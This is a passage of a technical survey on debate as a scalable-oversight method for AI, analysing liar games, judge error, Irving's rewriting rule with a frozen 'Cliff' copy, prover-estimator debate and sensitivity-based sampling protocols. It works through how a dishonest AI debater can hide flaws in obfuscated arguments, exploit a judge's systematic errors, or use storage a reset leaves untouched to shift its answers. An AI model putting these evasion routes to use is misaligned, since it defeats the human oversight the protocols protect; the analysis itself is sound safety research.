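Their result applies directly to an argument of 1,000 steps if the verifier needs to know whether each individual step is sound, because each step is then one digit. Suppose the verifier asks about every step k times and takes a majority vote. A liar can reverse the verdict on one step with just over k/2 lies, which is about 0.05% of the 1,000k answers. Raising k doesn't help, because the number of permitted lies grows with the number of questions. If the verifier stops asking about a step once its value is certain, the tolerable share of lies rises only to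 just under 0.1%.

Codes that tolerate lies in nearly a quarter of the answers use questions that combine many steps, such as whether an odd number of about 500 steps are sound. In the theory, such a question counts as one question and is no more likely than any other to receive a false answer. A human judge would have to examine all 500 steps to answer it, and a single mistake would reverse the answer.

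An opponent removes this difficulty by reducing the dispute to one step. With only two possible answers, sound or unsound, the majority is right as long as fewer than half of the answers about that step are lies. A limit on lies across the whole debate does not guarantee this. If the verifier has already asked 1,000 true-or-false questions and got right answers, a liar limited to 1% can still tell ten lies about the step that matters.

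### Corrupted messages in a long conversation

A debate is a conversation, and the separate field of interactive coding studies conversations over unreliable lines. Two people, each with private information, exchange messages to compute something together while an adversary changes a fraction of the transmitted symbols. Braverman and Rao, in *Towards Coding for Maximum Errors in Interactive Communication*, explain why protecting each message separately is not enough. In a conversation of R messages, the adversary can ruin the shortest one by changing only 1/(2R) of all symbols. The separate votes on 1,000 steps had the same weakness.

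Schulman showed in the 1990s how to protect any conversation against a constant fraction of errors, 1/240, while lengthening it by only a constant factor. His method makes each symbol depend on everything the speaker has sent so far. Once two histories differ, most of the symbols that follow differ too, so later symbols expose an earlier corruption, and both people can go back and repair it. Braverman and Rao raised the limit to just under 1/4 for conversations with a large enough set of symbols, and to just under 1/8 for those in bits.

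If the order of speaking is fixed, no method can tolerate an adversary who changes more than 1/4 of the symbols. One of the two people sends at most half of the symbols, and changing half of those can make two different inputs look equally plausible to the listener. For bits, Gupta and Zhang (2021) proved in *The Optimal Error Resilience of Interactive Communication Over Binary Channels* that the exact limit is 1/6, or one third of one speaker's half. One third was also the limit in the liar game, where the sender always knows what arrived. Gupta and Zhang reach 1/6 without that knowledge, so having it gives no advantage here. Their protocol can be exponentially longer than the original conversation, a drawback that *Efficient Interactive Coding Achieving Optimal Error Resilience Over the Binary Channel* (2022) set out to remove. Random errors are again easier to handle. According to *Bridging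 the Capacity Gap Between Interactive and One-Way Communication* (2016), Schulman's result implies that repeating symbols is enough for any error rate below 1/2.

We can learn little about a mistaken judge from these theorems. When a message is corrupted in transmission, the speaker still knows the original, so each further symbol can give the listener more evidence of it. But a mistaken judge sends the intended message, so even a perfect code would deliver the mistake intact. Rényi gives two causes of wrong answers, misunderstanding the question and not knowing the facts. Misunderstanding is somewhat like transmission noise, because rewording the question may help. If the judge doesn't know the facts, however, there is no correct original for further messages to recover.

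### Errors that use up no budget

In all of these games, each wrong answer counts against a limit. If the responder may lie at most nine times, ten identical answers to one question must be true. A judge with a persistent error has no such limit and can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

Suppose the first mistake in the 1,000-line calculation is in line 300, and the judge errs on only one question, believing that the total at line 500 is correct. Binary search starts at line 500 and moves into the second half. The judge correctly rejects every total it checks there, so the search ends by blaming line 501. If the verifier then rechecks the totals at lines 500 and 501, the judge again approves the first and rejects the second.

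Pelc studied a version of the game for permanent faults, such as a broken component that always gives the same false reading. The questioner may not repeat a question or ask its exact opposite, but can ask different questions that separate the same pair of items. With n items, the search is still possible if there are fewer than 2^(n−3) lies. For ten items, 256 different questions separate any given pair, so the questioner can tolerate up to 127 wrong answers.

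In the calculation, a question about the total at line 400 would expose the mistake at line 500 if the judge gets line 400 right. That is likely if the judge misread a digit at line 500. But if the judge has the wrong exchange rate in mind, the same belief may produce wrong answers at every line from 300 to 500. A limit on wrong answers would count each of these every time the verifier asked, so one misconception could exceed any small limit. A limit on the number of different questions the judge gets wrong, however often the verifier asks them, fits such a judge better.

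## Letting the opponent overturn a fraction of the judge's answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a debate based on such a limit. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones, and lets debater B overturn the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. Debater A can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers B overturns. Irving wrote the proposal for the UK AI Security Institute, which had named systematic human error as a weak point in its outline of a safety case for debate.

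### Safe with a perfect judge, unsafe with the real one

As in doubly-efficient debate, A and B argue about what a long computation M would conclude if it consulted the judge, H. Even a flawless protocol gives only M's conclusion, so that conclusion has to be safe to act on when M relies on H's actual answers, including the wrong ones. Irving calls this a lot to ask. M would have to repeat questions often enough to average out noise, and find different questions where H is systematically wrong.

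A designer is more likely to have a computation N that would be safe with a perfect judge, or with one who makes only random errors, but is unsafe with the real judge. For example, the 1,000-step check with 65 answers to each question tolerates a judge who errs independently on one answer in five, but not one who firmly believes that a flawed step 612 is sound.

In a separate comment, Irving splits the safety of debate into two questions: whether every perturbed version of the full computation is safe, and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. If the judge is systematically biased, some of those versions may be unsafe, and then it does not help for training to produce one of them.

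One can either change the debate protocol or build a sturdier M out of N and run the old protocol on it. Both routes need some assumption about H, because nothing protects against a judge who may be wrong about everything. Irving's candidate, which he labels claim G, is

Pr[H answers x wrongly] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ.

A question's weight is its probability under μ, so a persistent error counts once, at its question's weight. Irving leaves errors in known places to other remedies. He wants an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, that experiments can check and that leads to usable protocols.

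Claim G doesn't restrict where the errors occur, so the protocol has to tolerate them in the worst possible places. This worst case may be realistic. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### The rewriting rule

Irving adds one power to an ordinary debate in which A defends a claim and B attacks it. B chooses a classifier R, which marks each possible question as rejected or not. Two conditions apply:

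1. If the protocol asks the judge a question that R rejects, B may replace the answer with any other.
2. R may reject questions of total weight at most ε under μ.

Irving states that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when some argument for the claim holds no matter which answers are wrong, provided their total weight is at most ε. He gives no proof, but the reasoning is short. Once B has chosen R and the replacement answers, the rest is an ordinary debate about N with an altered judge, which A wins exactly when N accepts with those answers. B therefore wins if some permitted alteration makes N reject, and otherwise A wins.

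A may build its argument after B has chosen R, which seems to let A avoid the rejected questions. Suppose either of two questions would settle the claim, and each has a weight of 0.6%. With ε = 1%, B can overturn only one of them, so A can rely on the other. This doesn't contradict Irving's result, because the argument "at least one of these two holds" is itself robust.

The rule lets B correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose A's claim is false, but H's mistakes would lead N to accept it. Under claim G, those mistakes have a total weight of at most ε, so B can reject exactly those questions and write in the right answers. N then runs as it would with a perfect judge, and A loses.

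A dishonest B can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones, which makes true claims harder to defend. The judge may already be wrong on questions with total weight ε, and B may overturn correct answers to other questions with the same total weight. An honest A is therefore sure to win only if its argument tolerates wrong answers with total weight 2ε.

Because only B can overturn answers, a loss for A doesn't show that the claim is false. One could hold a second debate in which A defends the opposite claim. If claim G holds and B plays well, A can win at most one of the two debates. A may lose both, which would mean that the judge's answers are too unreliable to settle the question.

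### A chain and a majority

Take ε = 1% and suppose first that μ covers only the questions in the argument, with equal weights. In the argument of 1,000 steps, each question has a weight of 0.1%, so B may overturn ten answers but needs to overturn only one. Unequal weights don't help A, because the lightest of 1,000 steps can't weigh more than 0.1%. In general, an argument that needs all n steps fails whenever ε is at least 1/n.

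Now suppose the claim is that most of 999 studies support a treatment, and the judge would confirm 666 of them. To leave 499, one short of a majority, B has to overturn 167 answers, or 16.7% of the total. B can overturn only nine, so A wins. If the judge would confirm only 500 studies, B needs just one reversal to defeat the claim, as with the chain.

| Argument | Answers B must overturn | Their weight if μ covers only this argument | Their weight if μ covers a million questions |
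|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 1,000 necessary steps | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Majority, 500 of 999 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Majority, 666 of 999 | 167 | 16.7% | 0.017% |

As the last column shows, a wide margin isn't enough. If ε = 1% and μ spreads its weight evenly over a million questions, B may overturn 10,000 of them, more than enough to cover all 999 studies in the argument. For the large majority to survive at this ε, the studies must together carry about 6% of the total weight.

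B also looks for the questions with the least weight under μ. Suppose μ again covers only the 999 studies, but 200 of the 666 supporting ones are obscure and together have just 1% of the weight. B can overturn the answers on 167 of these, which make up 0.84% of the total weight, leaving only 499 supporting studies, less than a majority.

Rewording each question does little to protect the chain, for the same reason that separate votes on every step fail against a liar. With eleven wordings of each step, B has to overturn only six of the 11,000 answers, or 0.055%, compared with 0.1% with one wording. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing to make a computation robust, but under an overall limit on overturned answers, it works only when the result depends on few separate votes. A long chain does better if a program can check most of its steps, since B may overturn only the judge's answers. If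 20 steps of equal weight need human judgement and μ covers only those steps, each weighs 5%, and B can't overturn any of them.

The majority is vulnerable to correlated errors. Suppose 200 of the 666 supporting studies used the same faulty questionnaire, and the judge doesn't know it is faulty. Only 466 sound studies support the treatment, so the claim is false. The judge is wrong on 20% of the weight, claim G fails, and B can correct only nine of the 200 mistakes, so A wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises the general concern that existing protocols such as debate have no good solution for aggregating correlated evidence.

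### Cliff, the frozen copy

B can't write R down, because R needs an entry for every possible question, and there are around 2 × 10⁹⁰ questions of just 300 bits (roughly 40 characters of text). Irving's solution borrows cross-examination from doubly-efficient debate. After B reads the question under debate, the verifier saves a snapshot of B, which Irving calls Cliff. Each time the verifier checks whether R rejects a question, it restores the snapshot and asks Cliff. A and B both continue from a point after the snapshot, so they can take Cliff's decisions into account.

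*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains why a frozen copy is as good as a list. It studies a different protocol, in which the verifier restores a single prover to an earlier state. After each reset, the prover's reply depends only on the saved state and the new question, so its reply to every possible question is fixed before the verifier asks any, just as if it had written them all out. This holds only if the snapshot includes the prover's source of randomness and the prover has no external storage that the reset leaves untouched. A Cliff with such storage could record earlier requests and change its answers accordingly.

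The verifier checks the limit on R by drawing questions from μ and counting how many Cliff rejects. For ε = 1%, it could draw 3,300 questions and disqualify Cliff for rejecting more than 47. A Cliff that rejects 1% of questions then passes, and one that rejects 2% fails, each with a probability of at least 99%. Only Cliff answers these questions, so the test takes none of the judge's time. The requests must look the same in the test as in the debate, or Cliff could reject few questions during the test and many during the debate. A Cliff that passes with a rate slightly above ε makes the debate harder for an honest A, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

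Irving admits two difficulties. The first is that Cliff must work out a great deal in advance, because it decides without seeing A's argument and can't adjust its choices as the debate unfolds. If B only wants to correct the judge, Cliff can simply reject every question the judge would get wrong, and Claim G keeps those rejections within the limit. But Cliff then has to recognise mistakes very precisely. If the judge errs on 0.8% of questions and Cliff also rejects 1.5% of the correct answers by accident, it rejects about 2.3% in total and will almost certainly fail the test.

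One might instead build Cliff piece by piece as the debate moves down its tree of sub-questions, giving each branch a share of ε. The second difficulty is that different branches can ask the judge the same question. Suppose B assigns 0.5% to each of two branches, and both depend on whether a data set is reliable, a question with a weight of 0.4%. Counting a rejection of the judge's answer in both branches uses up 0.8%, twice the question's true weight. Counting it in only one requires the two parts of Cliff to agree, although they are built in different parts of the debate. If they disagree, the judge's answer is accepted in one branch and overturned in the other, so there is no longer a single set R. Irving thinks this may be fixable but doesn't know how.

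### Narrow questions

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked which questions have arguments robust enough to win. His analogy suggests there may be few. In it, the judge is not a human but an oracle that says whether any given program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program T, and μ is uniform over all programs. B can reject every question that bears on T, since these questions concern only a tiny fraction of all programs. A then wins only if it can settle the debate without the oracle, for example by running T until it stops.

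The numbers support him. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so even if 10²⁴ of them were relevant to T, their total weight would be less than one part in a million. Dai asked whether he was right to assume that B chooses R after seeing the question under debate. He was right for the protocol with Cliff, because the snapshot comes after the question.

Irving's reply in the thread addresses another of Dai's points but not this one. The obvious answer is to use a narrower μ, so that the relevant questions count for more. But this makes claim G more demanding, because a judge who is right on 99% of all questions may be wrong about most of those that concern T. The choice of μ affects both how hard it is for A to win and how much we have to assume about the judge.

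### Setting ε

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would put to a judge have no true answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied with two suggestions. In some cases, a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which can stand in for the truth if μ is known. The check need not be large. If such a team checked 300 of the judge's answers and found no mistakes, an error rate of 1% or more would be unlikely, since it would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But the check misses any mistake the team shares with the judge. It also can't be more accurate than the team, and people most want debate for questions that teams of experts can't answer either.

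The second suggestion is to pick a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the protocol starts to hinder progress, and then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing" but expects to need it for many safety parameters. It gives the most protection that still allows useful work on the task, because any argument that survives a large ε also survives a smaller one. But the resulting ε depends on the task, not on the judge. If useful work stops at ε = 1% and the judge is wrong on 3% of questions, B can't correct all the mistakes, and the procedure doesn't reveal this.

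Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought a single error rate was far too simple to describe human judges. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and how many they make also depends on their skill and the task. Some mistakes are mostly random, while manipulation can push people in a predictable direction. This is a problem for R because it sorts questions, not the circumstances in which the judge answers them. If flattery from A makes the judge accept an answer they would otherwise reject, the question alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. One could count everything the judge has read as part of the question, but that makes μ much harder to specify and test.

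### Debaters with limited computing power

Irving's result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. He was less sure what would happen with limits, because B could then overturn the judge's answers only on sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. Most sets have no short description. A model stored in 10¹³ bits can represent at most 2 to the power 10¹³ sets, a tiny fraction of all the subsets of 10⁹⁰ questions. The rule may still catch mistakes that follow from a single false belief, since B can overturn the judge's answer to every question where the judge would apply that belief. Persistent mistakes with no pattern are harder to catch, unless B can recognise each one when it sees the question.

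In 2025 Irving mentioned forthcoming work on efficiency limits in recursive debate and hoped to see whether the two approaches would combine. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which appeared the following month, limits the computing power of both debaters but treats the judge's answers as correct. The July 2026 revision still lists protection against systematic human error as future work.

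The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 also works for efficient debaters. B can win by showing that a few wrong sub-answers would upset A's argument, even if B doesn't know whether the judge has made those errors. Unlike Irving's rule, the protocol doesn't require B to name a set of questions in advance or to rewrite any of the judge's answers.

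## Debates that accept only arguments able to survive wrong steps

The third view is that a debate should reject any argument whose conclusion a few wrong steps could overturn. The two protocols that implement this view assume a judge who never errs. They were designed to solve a problem with the debaters, which is that an honest B may know that A's argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it.

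### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose A claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. A divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into five ranges and states that none of them contains a factor. One of these five statements is false, but B would have to factor the number to know which, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If B instead picks a range at random each round, and A divides that range into five again, the chance that B is still following the false statement after eight rounds is 1 in 390,625. Otherwise, A is defending a true statement and wins.

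Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Researchers had known for several years that it was theoretically possible, but it then arose in experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suspect that training could drift toward such arguments in some settings.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because A writes out the whole argument and B can check every step. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short for an AI system while the version a person could check is far too long to produce. The debaters then have to split the question recursively and look at only a few of the pieces, which lets A hide a flaw.

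### Estimates in place of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. A, the prover, splits the question into parts, and B, the estimator, says how likely each answer is to be correct. B doesn't have to find the flaw in A's argument.

1. A answers the question with yes or no, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives A a small reward if it agrees with A's answer.
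2. A says whether B's figure is too low, about right or too high. A also splits the question into q sub-questions, whose answers an agreed rule combines into an answer to the original one.
3. B states a probability for every possible combination of sub-answers.
4. A random draw from B's probabilities fixes the sub-answers, and the rule combines them into a 1 or a 0. If A said "too low", A scores this result minus B's earlier figure. If A said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" scores nothing. B's score is the opposite of A's.
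5. A picks one sub-question, and the debate continues with B's probability for it as the new figure in dispute.

After d levels, the judge answers the last question, and this answer replaces the random draw. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the initial reward is 1/4,096, the first round's score has a weight of 1/1,024, and the last round's score counts in full.

B now has a good reply to the false claim about the prime: exactly one of the five ranges contains a factor, and each is equally likely to contain it. Each statement that a particular range contains no factor then has a probability of 80%, while the claim that all five statements are true has a probability of zero. Suppose A picks a range and says that 80% is too low, and the judge decides whether that range contains a factor. A gains 0.2 in four cases out of five and loses 0.8 in the fifth, so on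 average it gains nothing.

But a dishonest B can give the same reply to a sound argument. Suppose A makes the argument of 1,000 necessary steps and the judge decides the chosen step directly, so that d = 1. B says that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. A knows that every step is right, but whichever one it picks, B gives that step a 99.9% chance of being right, and A receives only 0.001. If B had been honest, A would have received the initial reward, which is 1/16 when ρ = 4 and d = 1. So the protocol can't properly reward A for a true claim with a fragile argument.

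Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a stability condition. A way of splitting a question is ρ-stable if, for every ε, sub-answers that are each wrong with probability at most ε lead to a conclusion that is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. The chain of 1,000 steps needs ρ = 1,000, as B's reply shows. If the conclusion is that most studies in a large set support a claim, and two thirds of them do, ρ = 4 is enough, because reversing the majority means reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour. To deny the conclusion outright, B must therefore be off by at least 0.25 on some supporting study.

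The rising stakes turn this into a guarantee for an honest A. Suppose the claim is true and B's first figure is off by ε, so A loses the fraction ε of the initial reward. In the next round, B can give probabilities that contradict its first figure, and A gains the difference at a stake ρ times higher. If B instead gives probabilities consistent with its first figure, stability forces an error of at least ε/ρ on some sub-question. A picks the sub-question with the largest error, and because the stake has grown by a factor of ρ, B still stands to lose at least as much as before. B finally takes this loss when the judge answers. B therefore does best by telling the truth from the start, and A earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

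### An average guarantee and a reply made to measure

The protection against a dishonest A doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy A might use, some B of limited size keeps A's average payoff to at most

(share of questions A answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as B gets larger. The proof builds B's estimates by starting from complete ignorance and correcting them wherever A's own strategy could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure. It only shows that a few corrections are enough, and hence that a fairly small B exists.

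The bound on B's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-questions, because B has to give a probability for every combination of sub-answers. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-questions and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the theorem covers arguments that split into a few parts at a time, but not a survey of 99 papers in one step.

The guarantee is also an average over questions drawn from some distribution. If nearly all questions have a stable argument that A can carry through, then at equilibrium A answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly, which is more than 95% for ε = 1%. "Nearly all" is a strict condition. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, at most about 2.4 questions in a million may lack a stable argument, and at most the same number may have sub-questions A can't answer. The theorem doesn't restrict which questions A gets wrong, so they could include the most important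 ones.

The equilibrium is weaker than in earlier work. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a strategy and B then chooses a reply. Because the proof constructs B's strategy from A's, a B that does well against one A may lose to a slightly different one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to B for every update to A, so that B is always responding to A's current strategy.

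They say that arguments must be stable for debate to be useful, but not for it to be safe, because a dishonest A gains nothing from an unstable argument. The exception is that A can make a fragile argument stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote among them. This is safe only if the pieces are sufficiently independent, which the protocol doesn't check. They suggest using software-verifiable proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

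### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues found a way to use the same stability condition without asking B for any estimates. Their protocol relies on fractional block sensitivity, a number that measures how easily wrong sub-answers can reverse a conclusion. Take the rule that combines the sub-answers and the particular answers A has given. A set of sub-answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them together reverses the conclusion. Now give each sensitive block S a weight w_S of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-answer weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that this limit allows:

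ρ = max Σ w_S, where for every sub-answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, and every such program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual places weights t_i on the sub-answers:

ρ = min Σ t_i, where for every sensitive block S, the weights of the sub-answers in S add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them.

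Suppose A says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim about the majority. The claim fails once support drops to 49, so every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 papers. Giving each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 and the others zero makes every sensitive block weigh at least 1, with a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total is possible, because weight can be spread evenly over all sets of 17 supporting papers until each paper reaches its limit of 1. Each unit of block weight counts against 17 papers, and the 66 papers have a combined limit of 66, so the block weights also total 66/17. For larger literatures with two thirds in support, the value approaches 4.

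If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, reversing any one of them changes the result. Each of those 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ = 50.

| Sub-claims and A's answers | What reverses the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, all 99 in support | 50 papers | 2.0 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 in support | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in support | any one of the 50 | 50 |
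| 1,000 necessary steps, all sound | any one step | 1,000 |
| 1,000 necessary steps, only step 612 unsound | step 612 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same rule, but ρ depends on which side A takes. A's argument is as fragile as possible when A defends a long chain, and perfectly stable when A attacks the chain and can name the bad step.

If the blocks had to be whole and could not overlap, the 3.9 would fall to 3, because at most three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers. Proving a majority takes 50 supporting papers. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) notes that the fractional measure always lies between these two older measures, the number of whole blocks and the size of the proof. Up to a constant factor, it is also the number of questions a verifier choosing at random must ask to check an untrusted list of answers. Checking a claimed list of supporting papers can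 therefore take far less work than proving the majority from scratch.

Reversing each block S with probability ε × w_S changes each sub-answer with probability at most ε and the conclusion with probability ερ. An argument's fractional block sensitivity is therefore the smallest ρ for which it is ρ-stable.

### Where B should look

The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance. A begins by answering the question, and each of the d levels then goes as follows.

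1. A splits the current question into q sub-questions and answers all of them. A loses at once if the combining rule doesn't turn these answers into the one A has already given.
2. B solves the dual program. If the value exceeds the limit, A loses.
3. B picks sub-question i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights, and the debate moves on to it.

At the bottom the judge answers the remaining question, and A wins if its answer agrees with the judge's.

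The weights direct B to where a lie would have to be. In the example with 66 supporting papers, B picks one of the 66 at random and ignores the other 33, because a liar gains nothing by understating the support. In other arguments the weights are unequal. Suppose the conclusion also requires one particular data set to be genuine. A lie about the data set is enough on its own, so the data set has a weight of 1, while each supporting paper still has a weight of 1/17. The total is about 4.9, so B examines the data set 20% of the time and any given supporting paper 1.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues' robustness condition counts every answer equally and would guarantee only a value of about 100 for this argument.

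Li and colleagues prove that a false claim loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is the limit and d is the number of levels. If A's answer to the current question is wrong, at least one of its sub-answers must also be wrong, because otherwise the combining rule would have given the right answer and contradicted A. Let S be the set of wrong sub-answers. Correcting all of S reverses the conclusion, so S is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so B picks a sub-question from S with probability at least 1/ρ, and A must then defend another wrong answer. This happens at all d levels with probability at least ρ^(−d), after which the judge contradicts A.

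B only has to understand how the conclusion depends on A's answers, not which of them are wrong. This is enough to defeat the false claim about the prime. A's five statements must all hold, so ρ = 5 at the first split, and with a limit of 4, A loses before anyone looks for a factor. The same limit rules out honest arguments of that form, including most mathematical proofs.

At ρ = 4 and d = 5, a liar may lose only one run in 1,024. But an honest A with a stable argument never loses to a perfect judge, so one loss proves that A lied. Repeating the debate ρ^d × ln(1/δ) times, or about 4,716 times for δ = 1%, catches a liar with probability at least 1 − δ. If the argument rests on a bare majority at every level, with ρ = 50, this rises to 1.4 billion runs. A five-level tree with 99 branches at each node has 9.5 billion bottom questions, so for such fragile arguments the protocol saves very little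 over checking them all.

Each debater's prescribed strategy is dominant, meaning that it works whatever the other debater does. An honest A wins against every B, and B's sampling catches every dishonest A at the stated rate. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect training to reach an equilibrium in dominant strategies more reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they report no experiments. An honest A still has to answer every sub-question along the way, which comes to 495 per run with 99 branches and five levels.

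### Why no protocol can look much less

Li and colleagues also prove that on the order of ρ^d oracle questions are unavoidable if the judge is a black box. Suppose that B and the judge together ask the oracle at most m of the bottom questions. They may see the whole tree, talk to A and choose each question based on earlier answers. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, there is another possible judge for whom the conclusion is the opposite, yet the chance of accepting A's claim changes by at most m/ρ^d.

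The proof uses the block weights from the first program. For the whole tree, sensitive blocks can carry a total weight of at least ρ^d without any bottom question carrying more than 1. If a block is picked at random in proportion to its weight, any given question falls into it with probability at most 1/ρ^d. On average, at most m/ρ^d of the m questions fall into the block, so at least one block is this hard to hit. A judge who gives the opposite answer to everything in that block reaches the opposite conclusion, but B and the judge notice the difference only if they ask about the block. To be right 99% of the time about both this judge and the original one at ρ^d = 1,024, they need at least 1,004 questions, while the protocol needs about 4,716.

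Sensitivity was already known to multiply from level to level. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, showed that the sensitivity of a composed function is at most the product of the sensitivities of its parts, and equals that product under fairly general conditions. Li and colleagues must also assume that the bottom questions are all different, because if every branch ended in the same question, a single answer would settle the whole debate.

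The bound counts the questions B asks a simulated judge as well as those put to a person. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer for the same tree, but B then needs time of order q^d to look for the flaw. The theorem rules out keeping both the number of human answers and B's search time low.

It also applies only if the debaters can learn about the judge solely by asking questions. Some classical proof systems do much better because they use the internal description of a computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for human judgement, because it would require reading the code behind that judgement.

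### Noise at the final check

The protocol relies on one judgement at the end of each run, and the theorems assume that it is exact. Suppose instead that the judge slips with probability p, independently each time. An honest A, who gives the answer that the judge would give without slipping, now loses a run with probability p. A dishonest A arrives at the bottom with a wrong answer in at least ρ^(−d) of the runs and then loses unless the judge slips. In the remaining runs it has a right answer and loses only if the judge slips. Its chance of losing is therefore at least

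ρ^(−d)(1 − p) + (1 − ρ^(−d))p = p + ρ^(−d)(1 − 2p).

At ρ = 4, d = 5 and p = 0.05, an honest A loses 5% of its runs, and a dishonest one may lose only about 5.09%. A single loss, which would prove dishonesty if there were no noise, is therefore almost no evidence of it. Counting losses over many runs can still distinguish the two, but doing so with a 1% chance of error either way takes about 1.3 million runs. That number grows with the square of ρ^d, so the noise cancels most of what the protocol had saved.

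A majority vote at each final check fixes this. With 29 votes, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of a wrong majority to about 1 in 126,000, far below the 1 in 1,024 that the protocol has to detect. Over 4,716 runs, an honest A then has at most a 3.7% chance of losing even once, and a liar has at most a 1% chance of winning every run. This takes about 137,000 answers, roughly one for every 70,000 bottom questions in the tree with 99 branches. Hoeffding's bound is loose here, and an exact calculation shows that 13 votes per check keep an honest A's risk of any loss below 1%, for about 61,000 answers in all. Going from five levels to ten raises the number of runs to 4.8 million but the number of votes per check only from 29 to 46.

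People must also check that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-questions would settle the question above them. If the judge wrongly rejects a valid split 5% of the time, an honest A passes five such checks and the final one in 74% of runs. Keeping an honest A's total risk within the same 5% limit by voting on all six judgements takes 33 votes per judgement and about 930,000 answers.

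Prover-estimator debate is at least as vulnerable to judge error. Its last round has a stake of 1, while an honest A gains only 1/4,096 if B is honest too. In the completeness proof, A always says that B's estimate is too low when the right answer is yes. If B's final estimate is 100% and the judge wrongly says no 5% of the time, A loses 0.05 on average with this strategy, about 200 times what it gains. Unless votes decide the last round or A uses a different strategy, the judge would have to err less than once in 4,096 answers.

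All these repairs require the judge's errors to be independent each time it is asked. If the judge gets a question wrong every time, a vote repeats the error, and a dishonest B can abandon the prescribed sampling and steer the debate toward that question. Stability gives some protection against correlated errors, but this protection weakens quickly with depth. If the judge errs on each bottom question with probability at most p, then however the errors are correlated, the conclusion of a tree of depth d is wrong with probability at most ρ^d × p. At p = 5% and ρ = 4, this bound is 20% for one level and 80% for two. For three levels it exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

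When errors fall in the worst places, the share needed to reverse the result also declines as levels are added. Reversing a majority of 66 among 99 takes 17 wrong answers, or 17% of the total. With five levels of such majorities, it takes 17⁵ wrong answers, about 1.4 million, which is 0.015% of the bottom questions. If these questions all have equal weight and nothing else counts toward the limit, an opponent allowed to overturn 1% of the answers, as in Irving's proposal, could defeat a tree of three levels but not one of two.

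### Learning from wrong verdicts

An equilibrium describes debaters who already play well, but debaters have to learn to do so from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Questions arrive one at a time, and the debaters propose an answer, argue about it and see only the verdict, never the right answer. At the start, they know only a class of standards that includes the judge's. The paper measures their success by how many of their proposed answers are wrong.

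In this setting, each wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes. For every m above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes m mistakes if all verdicts are right, but on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus lower-order terms, so a learner given 1% wrong labels ends up wrong about 1% of the time. In debate, the debaters' error rate can settle at a large multiple of the judge's, and more training may not reduce it.

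These problems show what can happen but don't show what usually happens, because Lechner and colleagues constructed them for the proof. They also found cases in which two opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Dominant strategies don't remove this difficulty, because a debater that hasn't learned what the judge accepts can't follow the honest strategy, even though that strategy would win.

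## Random checks in place of an opponent

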